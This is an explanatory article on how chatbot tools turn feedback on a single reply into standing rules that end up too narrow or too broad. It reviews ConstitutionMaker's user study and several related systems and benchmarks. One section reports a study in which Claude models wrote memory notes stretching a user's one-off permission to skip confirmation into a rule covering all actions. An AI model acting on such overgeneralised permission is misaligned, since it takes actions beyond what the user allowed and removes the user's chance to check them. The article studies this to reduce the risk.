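# Over-specific rules drawn from a single criticised chatbot reply

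## How feedback on one reply becomes a standing rule

Some tools for building and customising chatbots let a person praise, criticise or rewrite a single reply, then use a language model to turn that feedback into a rule for all later conversations. This saves people from writing rules themselves, but the model has to infer a general wish from one exchange, and the resulting rule can be over-specific, meaning that it covers less than the person intended. Suppose a cooking chatbot suggests a walnut cake to someone with a nut allergy, and the person complains. If the model writes a rule against walnut cake, the chatbot could still suggest almond biscuits, whereas a rule against nuts would prevent both suggestions. The model can also make the opposite mistake and write a rule that is broader than the person intended.

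### Prompts, principles and constitutions

A language model's prompt is the text it receives. A chatbot's prompt usually contains instructions from whoever built the chatbot, followed by the conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message. The model stores nothing between replies, so each time the user writes, the software sends the whole prompt again, and the model produces the next reply from it.

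An ordinary correction works only while it remains in the conversation. If a user writes "shorter answers, please", the model processes that request before every later reply in the chat. When the user opens a new chat, the model no longer has the request.

This limit motivated *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google Research. It pointed out that users of ChatGPT and Google's Bard had to repeat such instructions in every new conversation. Users also had to know that a correction could change the chatbot's behaviour, and had to word it in a way that worked. Newer assistants have the same limit, except where a separate mechanism carries information over. For example, Anthropic's documentation for its coding assistant, Claude Code, says that every session starts with a fresh context (all the text the model is given).

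A principle, or rule, is a sentence in plain language that tells a chatbot how to behave, such as "Do not create harmful, sexist, or racist content". A list of principles for one chatbot is its constitution. Both words come from Constitutional AI, a training method that researchers at Anthropic published in 2022. People write the principles in advance, the model rewrites any of its replies that violate them, and the developers then train the model further on the rewritten replies. According to *SPRI* (2025), a paper on fitting principles to individual queries, each round of self-criticism uses a single principle picked at random. To work this way, a principle has to be broad enough to apply to almost any reply.

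Developers can also put a constitution in the prompt, which requires no training. The model processes the list of principles before each reply, so a new principle takes effect at once. However, including a principle in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it. Petridis and colleagues caution that a model may "forget" to apply older principles as the list grows, and they suggest training the model on the principles later to address this.

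### From a reaction to a rule in ConstitutionMaker

ConstitutionMaker is a web tool that turns feedback into rules in a chatbot's prompt. Google Research released the paper as a preprint in 2023, and Petridis, Wedin and colleagues published the conference version in the Intelligent User Interfaces proceedings in March 2024. The paper explains the tool through an imaginary music enthusiast, Penelope, who wants a chatbot that helps people discover new music.

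Penelope types in a name, MusicBot, and a rough description of what the chatbot is for. The tool then combines the description, the current list of principles and the conversation history into what Petridis and colleagues call the dialogue prompt. When the conversation grows too long for the model, the tool drops the oldest turns. When Penelope restarts the conversation, the tool deletes the history but keeps the description and the principles.

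She asks MusicBot about punk music, and the tool shows her the model's top three continuations of the prompt as candidate replies. She prefers the one that ends with a question, because it invites the user to keep talking. Each candidate has three buttons under it: "kudos" for praise, "critique" for criticism, and "rewrite".

If Penelope clicks kudos, the tool sends the reply to the language model and asks it for three reasons, called rationales, why the reply is good. She can pick one or type her own. Critique works the same way, with reasons why the reply is bad. So the rationale may be the person's own explanation or a guess by the model that the person found close enough.

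A person who rewrites a reply doesn't have to explain why. The model compares the two versions, writes out a "thought" about how they differ, and derives a principle from it. Earlier versions of the tool didn't include the thought, and their principles captured the difference less well.

Praise and criticism require one more step, which matters most for how specific the rule becomes. The tool sends the model the rationale in a few-shot prompt, which contains several worked examples of turning a rationale into a principle so that the model continues the pattern. The prompt also uses the conversation history so that the result is what Petridis and colleagues call a "specific, conditional principle".

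Their example is a critique of MusicBot: "The bot did not ask questions about the user's preferences." The resulting principle might be that MusicBot should "ask the user what genres or artists they currently listen to" before recommending music. The model has added a condition, since the rule applies only before a recommendation, and has narrowed "preferences" to genres and artists. Both changes make the rule easier to carry out, but they also settle questions that the critic left open. A listener's preferences might include an era, a mood or a language, and the chatbot might do well to ask about them when it explains the history of a genre as well as when it recommends an album.

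The tool then adds the principle to the dialogue prompt. After a critique, it also generates new candidate replies so the person can see the effect immediately. Penelope checks whether the principle matches what she meant and can edit it. She can also rewind the conversation to an earlier point to see whether the chatbot now behaves as she wanted. This tests the rule in the conversation it came from. Once she restarts, the exchange about punk disappears from the prompt, but any detail the model copied from it into the rule stays.

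### Why the tool aims for specific rules

The preference for specific rules came out of a small formative study, the kind designers run to learn what a tool should do before they build the final version. Petridis and colleagues watched two designers and six software engineers at a large technology company write principles for chatbots they chose themselves. All eight had some experience of writing prompts. They spent 25 minutes on the task, using an early version of ConstitutionMaker that had no buttons for praise, critique or rewriting, and then discussed what had been hard.

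Participants said it was hard to put into words what they liked or disliked about a reply, and then hard to turn that into an instruction. One was annoyed that the chatbot had not introduced itself but did not know how to phrase the rule. Concrete rules, which stated what should happen and when, generally worked better. The paper's example tells the chatbot to introduce itself at the start of the conversation and explain what it can help with.

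The evidence for this is modest. It comes from what eight people noticed during a short session and some follow-ups, without a controlled comparison of concrete and vague wordings, though it agrees with earlier research on prompt writing that Petridis and colleagues cite. The introduction rule is concrete without being narrow, because it applies to every conversation. A model that makes a rule concrete by borrowing details from one exchange can produce a rule that is also narrow, and the formative study did not look at that case. The later test of the finished tool, with fourteen participants, did find rules that were too specific.

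The study also produced 79 principles, from the workshop and the sessions after it, for chatbots such as a chemistry tutor, a travel agent and the game master of a role-playing game. Petridis and colleagues sorted them by type. Unconditional principles apply at every turn of the conversation. Some give the chatbot a constant personality ("Act grumpy all the time"), some restrict its topics, for instance to holiday planning, and some set the form of its replies ("Limit responses to 20 words").

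Conditional principles apply only in certain circumstances, and the circumstances can lie in different places:

- in the whole conversation so far, as in "Generate an itinerary after all the information has been collected";
- in the user's latest message, as in a rule for a food chatbot to suggest a different cuisine from the one the user ate the night before;
- in what the chatbot is about to do, as in "When providing a list of suggestions, use free text rather than bullet points".

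The MusicBot rule is conditional, like the bullet-point rule, because it applies only when the chatbot is about to recommend something. Some conditional principles also take several turns to carry out. One participant, for example, wanted the game master chatbot to put small obstacles in the player's way and let no action succeed on the first attempt.

A conditional principle can be too narrow in its condition, which determines when it applies, or in its content, which determines what the chatbot does. An unconditional principle can be too narrow only in its content. The ConstitutionMaker prompt steers the model towards conditional principles, yet many of the wishes in the collection, such as the grumpy manner or the word limit, have no condition. A person who dislikes long replies in general, but happens to complain after a question about punk, could end up with a rule about the length of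 explanations of musical genres.

### The same step in current systems

Google brought the method into products. Its PAIR team published an open-source library, and the documentation, PAIR's *Model Alignment*, gives the example of a prompt that asks for three uses for an item. Given scissors, the model suggests cutting paper, cloth and hair. When the user objects that the list has no creative uses, the library produces the principle "Include at least one creative use for the item". This rule is about as general as the complaint. It refers to "the item" rather than scissors, and there is no earlier conversation to draw a condition from. When new feedback relates to or contradicts an existing principle, the library can update or delete that principle instead of adding another.

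The library can also revise the prompt directly from the feedback. This takes one call to the model instead of the two that the principle route takes, but it leaves no separate list of rules to inspect. According to Google's *Model Alignment* page for developers, the "refine prompt" button in Vertex AI Studio, Google's development environment for AI applications, works this way.

Other systems extract rules from user logs, the stored records of past conversations, without anyone pressing a button. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents one called UNO, from Tsinghua University and TikTok. A language model processes the user's question, the first reply and whatever the user wrote next, and extracts rules that would have led to a better answer. In the paper's example, a user complains that a news report about an academic paper is too technical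 and lacks social impact, and the model derives two rules: use an accessible news style, and emphasise real-world impact. Under the extraction prompt, rules must be clear and actionable, and the model is to ignore remarks unrelated to the original question. The rules don't have to state when they apply. UNO can do without such conditions because it keeps each rule with the question that gave rise to it. The model then rewrites the old reply under the rules, and the pairs of old and new replies become training data for small add-on modules, each of which serves a group of similar questions.

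*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for coding agents, which are assistants that edit files and run commands on their own. Like ConstitutionMaker, it consults the recent conversation when the user makes a correction, but it does so to work out what the user was referring to, and it requires that the rule itself rest on the user's own words. It records the requested behaviour with its scope, conditions and any exceptions. It does not store instructions that belong to a single task, and a correction whose scope remains unclear does not become an active rule.

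Claude Code has a feature called auto memory, in which the assistant records rules or facts as notes and loads them in later sessions. One type of note, "feedback", holds the user's corrections and the approaches the user has confirmed, which correspond to critique and praise in ConstitutionMaker. Claude decides what is worth keeping, and users can read, edit or delete the notes. Each project has its own folder of notes, so a note can apply no more widely than that project. For rules that users write by hand, Anthropic gives the same advice that came out of the formative study, and recommends "Use 2-space indentation" over "Format code properly". Users can also attach a file pattern to a handwritten rule, so that it loads only when Claude works on matching files. The software then checks the condition, so the model does not have to judge whether it holds.

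When a model writes notes for itself, it can easily leave out the condition. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), five Claude models carried out minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with a phrase like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the model finished the job and could write a note. Depending on the model, between 69 and 94 per cent of the notes stated a rule for future sessions. In one note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", with deletions as an example. The user had made the remark during one small clean-up, so a rule covering every kind of action is too general, unlike the rule against walnut cake, which is too specific.

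## A user study of fourteen people writing chatbot rules

Petridis and colleagues tested the finished ConstitutionMaker with 14 people, and their paper contains the main direct evidence that feedback on one reply can produce an over-specific rule. Each participant used both the full tool and a reduced version. They preferred the full tool and wrote more rules with it. Rules written with the reduced version tended to be too vague to change the chatbot's behaviour, while the full tool occasionally produced rules that were too specific.

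### What the participants did

Petridis and colleagues recruited the participants by email and word of mouth at a large technology company. They were user-experience designers and researchers, software engineers and data scientists, with an average age of 32. All had written at least a few prompts, so they had more practice instructing a language model than many chatbot users.

Each participant spent 20 minutes writing rules for one chatbot with the full tool and 20 minutes writing rules for another with the reduced version. The chatbots were VacationBot, which helps people plan holidays, and FoodBot, which helps them plan meals. The researchers chose these subjects because most people have some experience of them and so would have opinions about the replies. They also supplied each chatbot's name and description so that participants could concentrate on the rules.

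The reduced version showed one reply at a time instead of three. It had no buttons for praise, critique or rewriting, so participants had to write every rule themselves. They could still rewind the conversation to see what a rule did. Half of the participants used the full tool for VacationBot and half used it for FoodBot. The researchers varied which version came first so that practice would not favour either one.

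Participants pretended to be chatbot designers. The researchers encouraged them to write at least ten rules per chatbot, but told them to write a rule only if they thought it would help future users. A rule that suited only the participant's own conversation would therefore miss the aim, even if the participant was happy with the next reply.

### Ratings and number of rules

Twelve of the 14 participants preferred the full tool. They also rated both versions on five statements, from 1 for strong disagreement to 7 for strong agreement. Four of the five ratings differed clearly between the versions:

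| Statement, in short | Full tool | Reduced version | Test statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could write rules that effectively guide the bot | 5.79 (1.01) | 4.0 (1.51) | 8 | .007 |
| It was easy to turn my feedback into rules | 5.86 (0.91) | 3.93 (1.39) | 10.5 | .006 |
| I could write rules quickly and efficiently | 5.86 (1.51) | 3.64 (1.34) | 5 | .004 |
| I had to work hard mentally to write rules | 3.0 (1.41) | 5.21 (1.78) | 1.5 | .002 |

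The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which measure how far the ratings spread around the average. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equal. The researchers used the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between each person's two ratings, and applied a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold when a study runs several tests. With five tests, the threshold falls from the usual .05 to .01, and all four p-values are below that. The paper labels the test statistic Z, but its low values go with low p-values, as they would for the sum of ranks in a Wilcoxon test.

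The fifth statement was about whether participants could think of diverse rules for different situations. Here the difference was not statistically significant (test statistic 19, p = .06). Participants felt they had been creative and had written fairly diverse rules with the reduced version too.

Participants wrote an average of 6.78 rules per chatbot with the full tool (standard deviation 2.11) and 4.42 with the reduced version (1.24). The difference was significant in a paired t-test, which compares each person's two totals (t(13) = 4.73, p < .001). Both averages were below the suggested ten. Writing more rules may also not help, since a model might forget older ones.

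Only the full tool had the three candidate replies and the feedback buttons, so the study can't separate their effects, though participants' comments suggest that both mattered. With the reduced version, people mostly wrote a rule when the chatbot did something odd. One participant, P8, explained, "If it's already doing the right thing it doesn't need a rule from me." With three replies to compare, participants usually picked the one they liked most and praised it if it had a quality that their rules did not yet cover. For example, P1 asked FoodBot for easy vegetarian dishes, noticed that one reply described each dish and explained why it was easy, and chose a ready-made reason that mentioned this.

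### Where the 95 rules came from

Participants produced 95 rules with the full tool, and Petridis and colleagues recorded which feature each one came from. For praise and critique, they also recorded whether the participant had picked one of the model's suggested rationales or written their own.

| Origin of the rule | Rules | Rationale picked from the model's list | Rationale written by the participant |
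|---|---|---|---|
| Praise ("kudos") | 40 | 37 | 3 |
| Critique | 28 | 8 | 20 |
| Rewriting the reply | 13 | – | – |
| Written by hand | 14 | – | – |

The model therefore wrote the first draft of 81 of the 95 rules. For 45 of those, it also wrote the reason it based the rule on. In those cases, the participant only clicked on a reply, chose one of three reasons, and accepted or edited the result.

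Participants accepted a suggested reason for 37 of the 40 rules that came from praise, but wrote their own for 20 of the 28 that came from critique. Rules from praise therefore depended much more on model-generated guesses about why the person was pleased. The study did not investigate this difference. One possible explanation is that people who dislike a reply usually have a particular fault in mind, while people who like a reply may accept any flattering reason that sounds true. There were exceptions, such as P9, who could not say what had bothered him about a reply until he saw the suggestions.

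Rewriting was less popular because participants found it cumbersome. They preferred to describe what they liked or disliked and let the tool write the rule.

### Vague rules and over-specific rules

Participants had trouble finding the right level of detail for their rules, and each version of the tool led to a different kind of mistake. With the reduced version, they often wrote rules that were too vague. P11 wrote this rule for FoodBot: "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences." P11 wanted the chatbot to ask about preferences and allergies before it produced a meal plan. The rule doesn't mention asking, or when to ask, so a chatbot could follow it without visibly changing its replies. Petridis and colleagues found that such rules often had no effect on the replies, which frustrated the participants.

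They attribute the vagueness to the reduced version's resemblance to ordinary chat. Without the extra replies and buttons, P3 found it easier to imagine being a user of the chatbot. In that frame of mind, participants phrased their rules much like conversational remarks and left out what a designer would need to specify.

People give vague feedback in other settings too. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to chatbots, often resorted to instructions such as "Improve the flow" or "Fix the vocabulary". One said it was hard to explain why a reply was wrong. Those who got better results often gave more detailed instructions, for instance by breaking a task into smaller ones. A tool that adds detail to people's feedback therefore addresses a common problem, but it may add a detail the person did not care about.

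With the full tool, some rules were too specific. Petridis and colleagues call these "rare instances" and say they occurred less often than the vague rules did with the reduced version. They describe one case in detail.

### How P7's praise became a rule about budgets

P7 was using the full tool to write rules for VacationBot. He asked the chatbot to help him narrow down a few holiday options, and it replied with questions, although no rule required this. P7 liked that it gathered context before giving advice.

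He clicked "kudos" and picked a ready-made reason, that the chatbot had asked about the user's budget before recommending a destination. The tool turned this reason into the rule "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options." Once the rule was in the prompt, VacationBot asked only about the budget before making a recommendation.

The case began with praise for VacationBot, which was already doing what P7 wanted. The rule meant to preserve this behaviour made it worse, so P7 would have been better off with no rule, whereas the rule against walnut cake would at least have prevented one bad suggestion.

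The rule lost its generality when P7 chose the reason. He was pleased that the chatbot was gathering context, but the reason he picked mentioned only the budget. The tool turned that reason into a rule quite faithfully, so a more accurate conversion would not have helped. To recover what P7 wanted, the model would have had to look beyond the reason to the reply itself, or ask him. Petridis and colleagues do not report what the other two reasons were, so it is unclear whether P7 passed over a better one.

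The result also depended on how the model applied the rule. The rule requires a question about the budget but does not forbid other questions, and a person given the same instruction might well have kept asking about dates or interests. VacationBot behaved as though only the budget were worth asking about. Another model might have applied the rule differently, but the study used only one.

Petridis and colleagues blame the workflow, because participants gave feedback on each reply instead of on a whole conversation. P8 suggested going through a complete conversation as a user before analysing it as a designer. This might have helped P7, who would probably have noticed in a full conversation that several of the chatbot's questions were useful. But the same workflow also produced rules that suited the participant, so feedback on a single reply does not always make a rule too narrow.

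### Other rules from single exchanges

P4 also used the full tool for VacationBot, and her exchange was similar to P7's. She mentioned that she was planning a week in Japan, and the chatbot immediately produced a seven-day itinerary. She wrote her own critique, that the reply "does not take into account the user's interests". Under the resulting rule, when a user mentions a location, the chatbot should "ask them questions about what they are interested in before providing an itinerary". P4 said the tool had put her idea into words a little better than she could have.

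P4's and P7's rules both require the chatbot to ask something before it makes a suggestion, but P7's names a single topic, while P4's leaves open which interests to ask about. P4 had supplied the general word "interests" herself, and the model kept it. Her rule still takes some details from the exchange, since it applies when the user names a place and wants an itinerary. Its wording doesn't cover someone who asks for two weeks anywhere warm, though P4 would presumably want the chatbot to ask about that person's interests too.

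P5's case shows that praise can also lead to a broad rule. She began her conversation with VacationBot by saying that she wanted suggestions for her family, which included two young children. When she later asked for hikes, only one of the three candidate replies mentioned that its suggestions were good for young children. She praised that reply, and the rule became "Consider information previously inputted by the user when providing recommendations." The rule doesn't mention children or hiking, so it would also apply to a user who had mentioned a bad knee or a fear of flying. If the model had stayed as close to the detail of the reply as it did for P7, the rule might only have required the chatbot to mention whether a hike suits young children.

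P5's rule is probably closer to what she wanted than such a narrow version would have been. But "consider information" is not much more concrete than P11's "be cognizant", which the paper gives as an example of a rule too vague to work. Petridis and colleagues present P5's rule as a success because the three replies helped her notice something she would have missed. They do not report whether the rule changed any later reply.

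People can also draw too broad a rule from one exchange without a model's help. P2, using the reduced version, asked VacationBot for dog-friendly hotels in the San Francisco Bay Area. It suggested three, and he wanted more, so he wrote "Provide >= 10 recommendations." Later he asked which restaurant it recommended from a list of dog-friendly ones. It listed good points of all the options, so he added a rule telling it to give only one recommendation when asked for one. VacationBot then alternated between the two rules. P2's first rule was too general because he wanted a long list of hotels on that occasion, but the rule applied to every recommendation. Conflicts between rules came up with both versions of the tool, and the researchers again attributed them to feedback on single turns.

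### What the study did not measure

Petridis and colleagues sorted the 95 rules by the feature that had produced them, but did not judge whether each one was too narrow, too broad or about right. The paper therefore gives no count of over-specific or vague rules, and its description of over-specific rules as "rare" is an impression from watching the sessions and interviewing the participants.

The way participants tested their rules may also have made over-specific rules look rarer than they were. Participants could rewind the conversation that had produced a rule and check whether the next reply improved. If a rule is too vague, they can see this quickly because the reply doesn't change. But a rule that is too narrow will usually pass, since it fits the conversation it came from, and the problem appears only in later conversations. P7's rule was noticed because it changed the chatbot's questions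 as soon as it took effect. Other rules may have been just as narrow without anyone noticing in 20 minutes.

The study did not test the rules on held-out conversations, meaning conversations that played no part in writing them. Participants chose their own conversations, and Petridis and colleagues note that participants often followed their own interests or tried only the most common requests. No one else used the finished chatbots, although participants were supposed to be writing for future users. The researchers also acknowledge that participants may have known little about food or travel, or had no strong opinions about them.

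All the results come from one language model. The preprint does not name it and describes it only as one that people can prompt in the same way as GPT-3 (2020) or PaLM (2022). Current models are much more capable, and the study provides no evidence about how they would write or apply such rules.

Another weakness of the ratings is that participants knew which version they were using and were judging their own rules. A later study suggests how much this can matter. *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) adapted ConstitutionMaker's method so that experienced counsellors could create simulated patients for novices to practise on. The counsellors described a difficult case from their own past and then gave feedback on the simulated patient's replies. The 25 counsellors liked the process about as much as the ConstitutionMaker participants had, giving it an average of 6.04 on the same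 seven-point scale for writing rules that effectively guide the simulation and 6.12 for ease.

They also rated the simulated patients with rules as more authentic than those based on the written description alone, by 0.80 points. Louie and colleagues then asked five of the counsellors to judge transcripts from all the patients without knowing which ones had rules. The judges also rated the patients with rules as more authentic, but by only 0.31 points. On readiness for use in training, the gain was 0.64 points for the creators and 0.39 for the judges. Both groups saw an improvement, but the creators saw a larger one. One creator thought their patient talked like a real person, while a judge who read the transcript found it formulaic and robotic. The ConstitutionMaker ratings may have a similar bias, but that study had no outside judges to check.

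Louie and colleagues also provide the closest thing to an error rate for rules made in this way. The counsellors created 123 rules and had to edit about 14 of them (11.4 per cent) by hand. The conversion step was supposed to produce rules that held beyond the original conversation, but one counsellor still found it hard "to frame the feedback in an overarching way" instead of commenting on one part of a reply. Another found that the patient did not always follow the feedback, and that repeating it made the tool write new rules too similar to the old ones. Louie and colleagues do not separate edits that widened a rule from edits made for other reasons, so the 11.4 per cent is not a rate of over-specific rules. It also leaves out any narrow rule that a counsellor accepted unchanged.

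## What makes a rule too specific, too vague or too broad

The same rule can be too specific for one user and right for another. "Do not suggest walnut cake" is too specific for someone with a nut allergy, because the chatbot could still offer almond biscuits, but it is right for someone who only dislikes walnut cake. Judging whether a rule is too specific therefore requires comparing its wording with what the user wanted and what the chatbot does later.

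### Intended, stated and applied scope

A rule's intended scope is the set of situations in which the user would want the behaviour. Its stated scope is the set its wording covers, and its applied scope is the set in which a given model acts on it. For the allergic user, the intended scope is every request where the chatbot might suggest something with nuts in it. The stated scope of the rule against walnut cake is the few requests where the chatbot would otherwise suggest that cake. The applied scope depends on the model, since one might extend the rule to walnut bread while another, with forty rules in its prompt, might fail to apply it and suggest the cake.

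Anyone can tell the stated scope from the rule's wording, at least roughly. Finding the applied scope requires running the model on many conversations. The intended scope is the hardest to establish, because the user may never have worked it out. In the ConstitutionMaker study, participant P9 picked a ready-made reason for disliking a reply and afterwards called it "at least one of many potential reasons".

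A rule's stated scope can include exceptions as well as conditions, but a passing request need not become an exception. If a user who once asked for concise answers later writes "be detailed this time", Zhou and colleagues' system applies the request to the current task and leaves the stored preference unchanged. The words "this time" limit the request to that task. A complaint such as "too long" includes no such limit, so whoever writes the rule has to guess how widely the complaint applies.

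### A notation for rules that grow too broad

Liang and colleagues, whose models wrote notes about skipping confirmation, express scope in symbols. H is the history, meaning the interaction in which the memory arose. The memory itself is m, either a note or a raw transcript, and π is the agent that later uses it. Then:

- sc(H) is the set of situations for which the history justifies the learned preference or procedure;
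- sc(m) is the set of situations that the memory's stated scope covers;
- sc_π(m) is the set of situations in which agent π acts on the memory.

A note is too broad as soon as it is written if sc(m) contains a situation that sc(H) does not. In symbols, this is sc(m) ∖ sc(H) ≠ ∅, where ∖ removes from the first set everything that is also in the second, and ∅ is the empty set. Liang and colleagues call this write-time overgeneralization.

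Suppose the agent acts on the memory in a situation x outside sc(H). If x is inside sc(m), the agent has followed a note that was too broad. If x is also outside sc(m), the agent has applied the memory beyond its wording, which is read-time overgeneralization. A raw transcript only records the history, so sc(m) = sc(H), and any unjustified action based on it must be read-time overgeneralization.

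Their minimal example has one context, c₀, in which the agent may act without asking. Everywhere else, acting without asking does harm and checking first is safe. A note can keep the context or drop it:

- m_full = (act, c₀)
- m_gist = (act, ·), where the dot stands for any context.

An agent that follows the wording exactly does no harm with m_full, which includes the condition. With m_gist, which omits the condition but is still correct about the original chore, the agent does harm whenever the new situation differs from c₀. Its rate of harmful actions is therefore P(x ≠ c₀), the probability of meeting such a situation. If one later session in five matches the original chore, the rate is 80 per cent.

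Liang and colleagues used a language model to rate how broad real notes were on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion (level 0) to general permission that includes irreversible actions affecting other people (level 4). The scale suits permissions because they nest, so permission for every deletion includes permission for any particular one. Many chatbot rules don't nest, so no single scale of breadth can rank them. For example, a rule to ask about budgets and a rule to ask about interests overlap in when they apply, but neither includes the other. Even for permissions, a note's stated scope was a poor guide to how broadly it was applied, since notes rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions almost as often as the broadest ones.

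### What the notation leaves out

None of these symbols stands for what the user wanted. Liang and colleagues didn't need one, because they scripted the users and chose every later task to lie outside sc(H). Checking with the user was always safe in their example, so a note that was too narrow would have led to one unnecessary question. But if the user has a nut allergy, a rule that is too narrow is dangerous.

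A rule can match the history exactly, with sc(m) = sc(H), and still miss part of the intended scope I. In other cases, the rule is narrower than the history justifies. Suppose someone mentions a nut allergy and later complains about the walnut cake. The history then justifies a rule against all nuts, and a model that writes a rule against only walnut cake has ignored evidence it had. Converting the history into a rule more carefully would fix this.

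The other person has the same allergy but writes only "no walnuts, please", so a rule against walnuts matches the history. If the model extended the rule to all nuts, it would be overgeneralizing by Liang and colleagues' definition, though it would happen to be right. The exchange doesn't mention an allergy, so the model could learn of it only by asking the user or from a later conversation.

P7's budget rule falls somewhere in between. The reply he praised contained several questions, but the reason he selected mentioned only the budget. The rule matches the history exactly if "history" means only that reason, but the whole exchange arguably justifies a rule about gathering context.

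Checks on stored memories can have the same gap. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how memory affects the diversity of a model's replies, uses a language model to judge whether each memory is supported by the conversation it came from. A memory fails the scope check if, for example, it records that the user prefers C examples in ANSI C after the user says "rewrite this snippet in ANSI C" once. The judge can label this a one-off requirement, meaning that the memory turns a constraint on a single task into a standing preference. It can label a memory overgeneralized when the preference is real but the evidence for it is narrower or weaker than the memory implies.

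The list has no label for a memory that is narrower than the evidence. The scope check fails only memories that inflate what the user said, so the rule against walnut cake would pass whether or not the user had mentioned an allergy. An audit with this checklist would therefore miss any over-specific rules.

The same process can produce both errors. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), language models repeatedly rewrote records of past tasks, such as puzzles and simulated shopping, into general lessons. Sometimes the rewriting removed the conditions under which a lesson applied, and the lesson then interfered with neighbouring tasks. But when the records were near-duplicates, the lessons fitted those instances too closely and transferred poorly even within the same kind of task. A single criticised reply is about as narrow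 a set of records as possible, which would point towards over-specific rules. The parallel is loose, though, because these lessons came from attempts at tasks with checkable results, not from complaints about a reply.

### Narrow conditions and narrow content

A rule's scope is the set of situations where it applies, so it describes the rule's condition well but not its content. In the minimal example, both notes have the same content, "act", and differ only in when it applies. Other rules apply in the right situations but have the wrong content, which their scopes don't show.

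The budget rule is one of these. Its condition, "before providing vacation options", fits what P7 wanted, since he liked being asked questions before he got advice. But its content, a question about the budget, is only a small part of gathering context. Someone who compared only the stated scope with the intended scope would miss this error. The opposite error would be a rule such as "When the user asks about a beach holiday, ask about their budget, dates and interests". Its content is fine, but its condition leaves out users who want to go to the mountains.

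For prohibitions, the division between condition and content depends partly on wording. "Never suggest walnut cake" has no condition and narrow content. "When you are about to suggest walnut cake, suggest something else" forbids the same thing but has a narrow condition. The division depends less on wording for rules that require an action. Rewriting the condition of the budget rule, for example, will not make the rule mention travel dates.

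A tester can find a condition that is too narrow by trying the rule in new situations where it should apply. Content that is too narrow can show up in the situation that produced the rule, but only if the tester compares the new reply with the one the chatbot would have given without the rule.

Vagueness is also a fault of content, and it differs from breadth. P11's rule that FoodBot should "be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences" has the broadest possible condition, since it applies at every turn, but it is vague because it doesn't settle what the chatbot should do. "Never mention food" would be far too broad for a cooking chatbot, but it is clear. A general rule can be clear too. In Petridis and colleagues' formative study, someone wrote for a travel chatbot, "Ask questions one-by-one to get an idea of their preferences." This rule names no topic, yet anyone reading a transcript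 could tell whether the chatbot had complied, and it would have suited P7 better than the rule he got.

Petridis and colleagues treat a very similar sentence, about asking follow-up questions to understand the user's preferences, as an abstract rule that needs clarifying. They suggest asking its writer, "What kind of follow up questions should be asked?" That may help if the writer has particular questions in mind, but if the writer answers "budget", the result is P7's rule again.

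### Three ways a rule can fail

A rule can fail by having no effect in a situation where the user wanted it, so that the situation is in the intended scope I but not in the applied scope sc_π(m). The wording may be too narrow to cover the situation, as with walnut cake and almond biscuits. The content may also be too vague to change the reply, or the model may fail to apply a good rule. These failures look the same to the user, because the chatbot carries on as before. However, a narrow rule needs widening, a vague one needs more detail, and a good one that wasn't applied needs neither.

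A rule can also apply where the user wanted it to but displace something the chatbot already did well. The budget rule, for example, made VacationBot stop asking its other questions. Comparing the scopes of possible rules cannot reveal this failure, because the situation falls within all of them. Petridis and colleagues describe over-specific rules as ones that "applied too strictly to certain portions of the conversation", which fits this failure better than it fits a gap in coverage. The budget rule, the only over-specific rule their paper describes in detail, therefore fails in a different way from the rule against walnut cake, and evidence about one kind of failure is little help in estimating how common the other is.

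The remaining failure is that the model acts on the rule where the user did not want it. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, a paper on training models from spoken-style feedback, sort test questions in a way that makes this failure easier to see. Their example is an instruction to answer specific Python coding questions with nothing but a code snippet:

| Type of question | Example | What should happen |
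|---|---|---|
| In scope | Write a basic Queue class in Python | The reply is only code |
| Near scope | Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP? | The reply stays as it was |
| Out of scope | When did the Haitian revolution begin? | The reply stays as it was |

The near-scope questions resemble the in-scope ones in wording or subject, so they test whether the model has learned where the rule stops applying or just reacts to the word "Python". A test with only in-scope and out-of-scope questions could miss the difference. Stephan and colleagues report that when they put such feedback in the prompt, models applied it where it was irrelevant. Much of this feedback includes its own limits, as in "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", so the models were going beyond the stated scope. In Liang and colleagues' terms, this is read-time overgeneralization.

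It is harder to tell where a rule stops applying when the wording doesn't show it. For *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) built pairs of situations with the same user preference and request but different circumstances, so that the preference should guide only one of the two answers. The circumstances include who else is present, whom the user is choosing for, how much time or money there is, and how the user feels.

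In one pair of situations, a user who accepts only single-origin pour-over coffee asks what to buy at a market stall. The user's wristband holds plenty of credit in the first situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. When Claude Opus 5 chose among four ready-made replies, it picked the pour-over for the first situation and the ordinary drip coffee for the second. When it wrote its own answer to the second, it began "Skip the urn" and advised the user to put off having coffee and visit another shop. The user still had the same preference, but it no longer fitted the choice they had to make.

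The user in this example never said "unless I can't afford it", and few people would think to. Yet two people who independently judged 200 such pairs agreed 99.25 per cent of the time on whether the preference applied. So a preference's intended scope can have limits that the user never states but other people find obvious, at least in situations written to have a clear answer. A rule may not need every exception spelled out, provided the model applying it can recognise these limits.

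Lu and colleagues also measure how often a model uses the preference where it fits, minus how often it uses it where it doesn't. A model that always uses the preference scores zero, as does one that never uses it. A test that counts only successes in the intended situations would give the first model full marks. Neither test would necessarily catch crowding out, because the model does use the rule in a situation that calls for it.

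### When a specific rule is right

Some rules ought to be specific. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, encountered this in a system where one language model rewrites another's instructions, mostly for reviewing contracts and checking compliance. The rewriting model works from test cases that the reviewing model got wrong, so it is prone to writing rules that fit only those cases. But a ban on specific numbers would have excluded good rules too, because real contract policy contains thresholds and prohibitions.

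Wahi's solution is to look at what a rule is anchored to. A rule anchored to instances relies on details of particular test cases, such as a company's name, the exact wording of a clause, or a threshold worked out from the cases that happened to fail. A rule anchored to the domain would remain correct "if every case in that set were replaced tomorrow".

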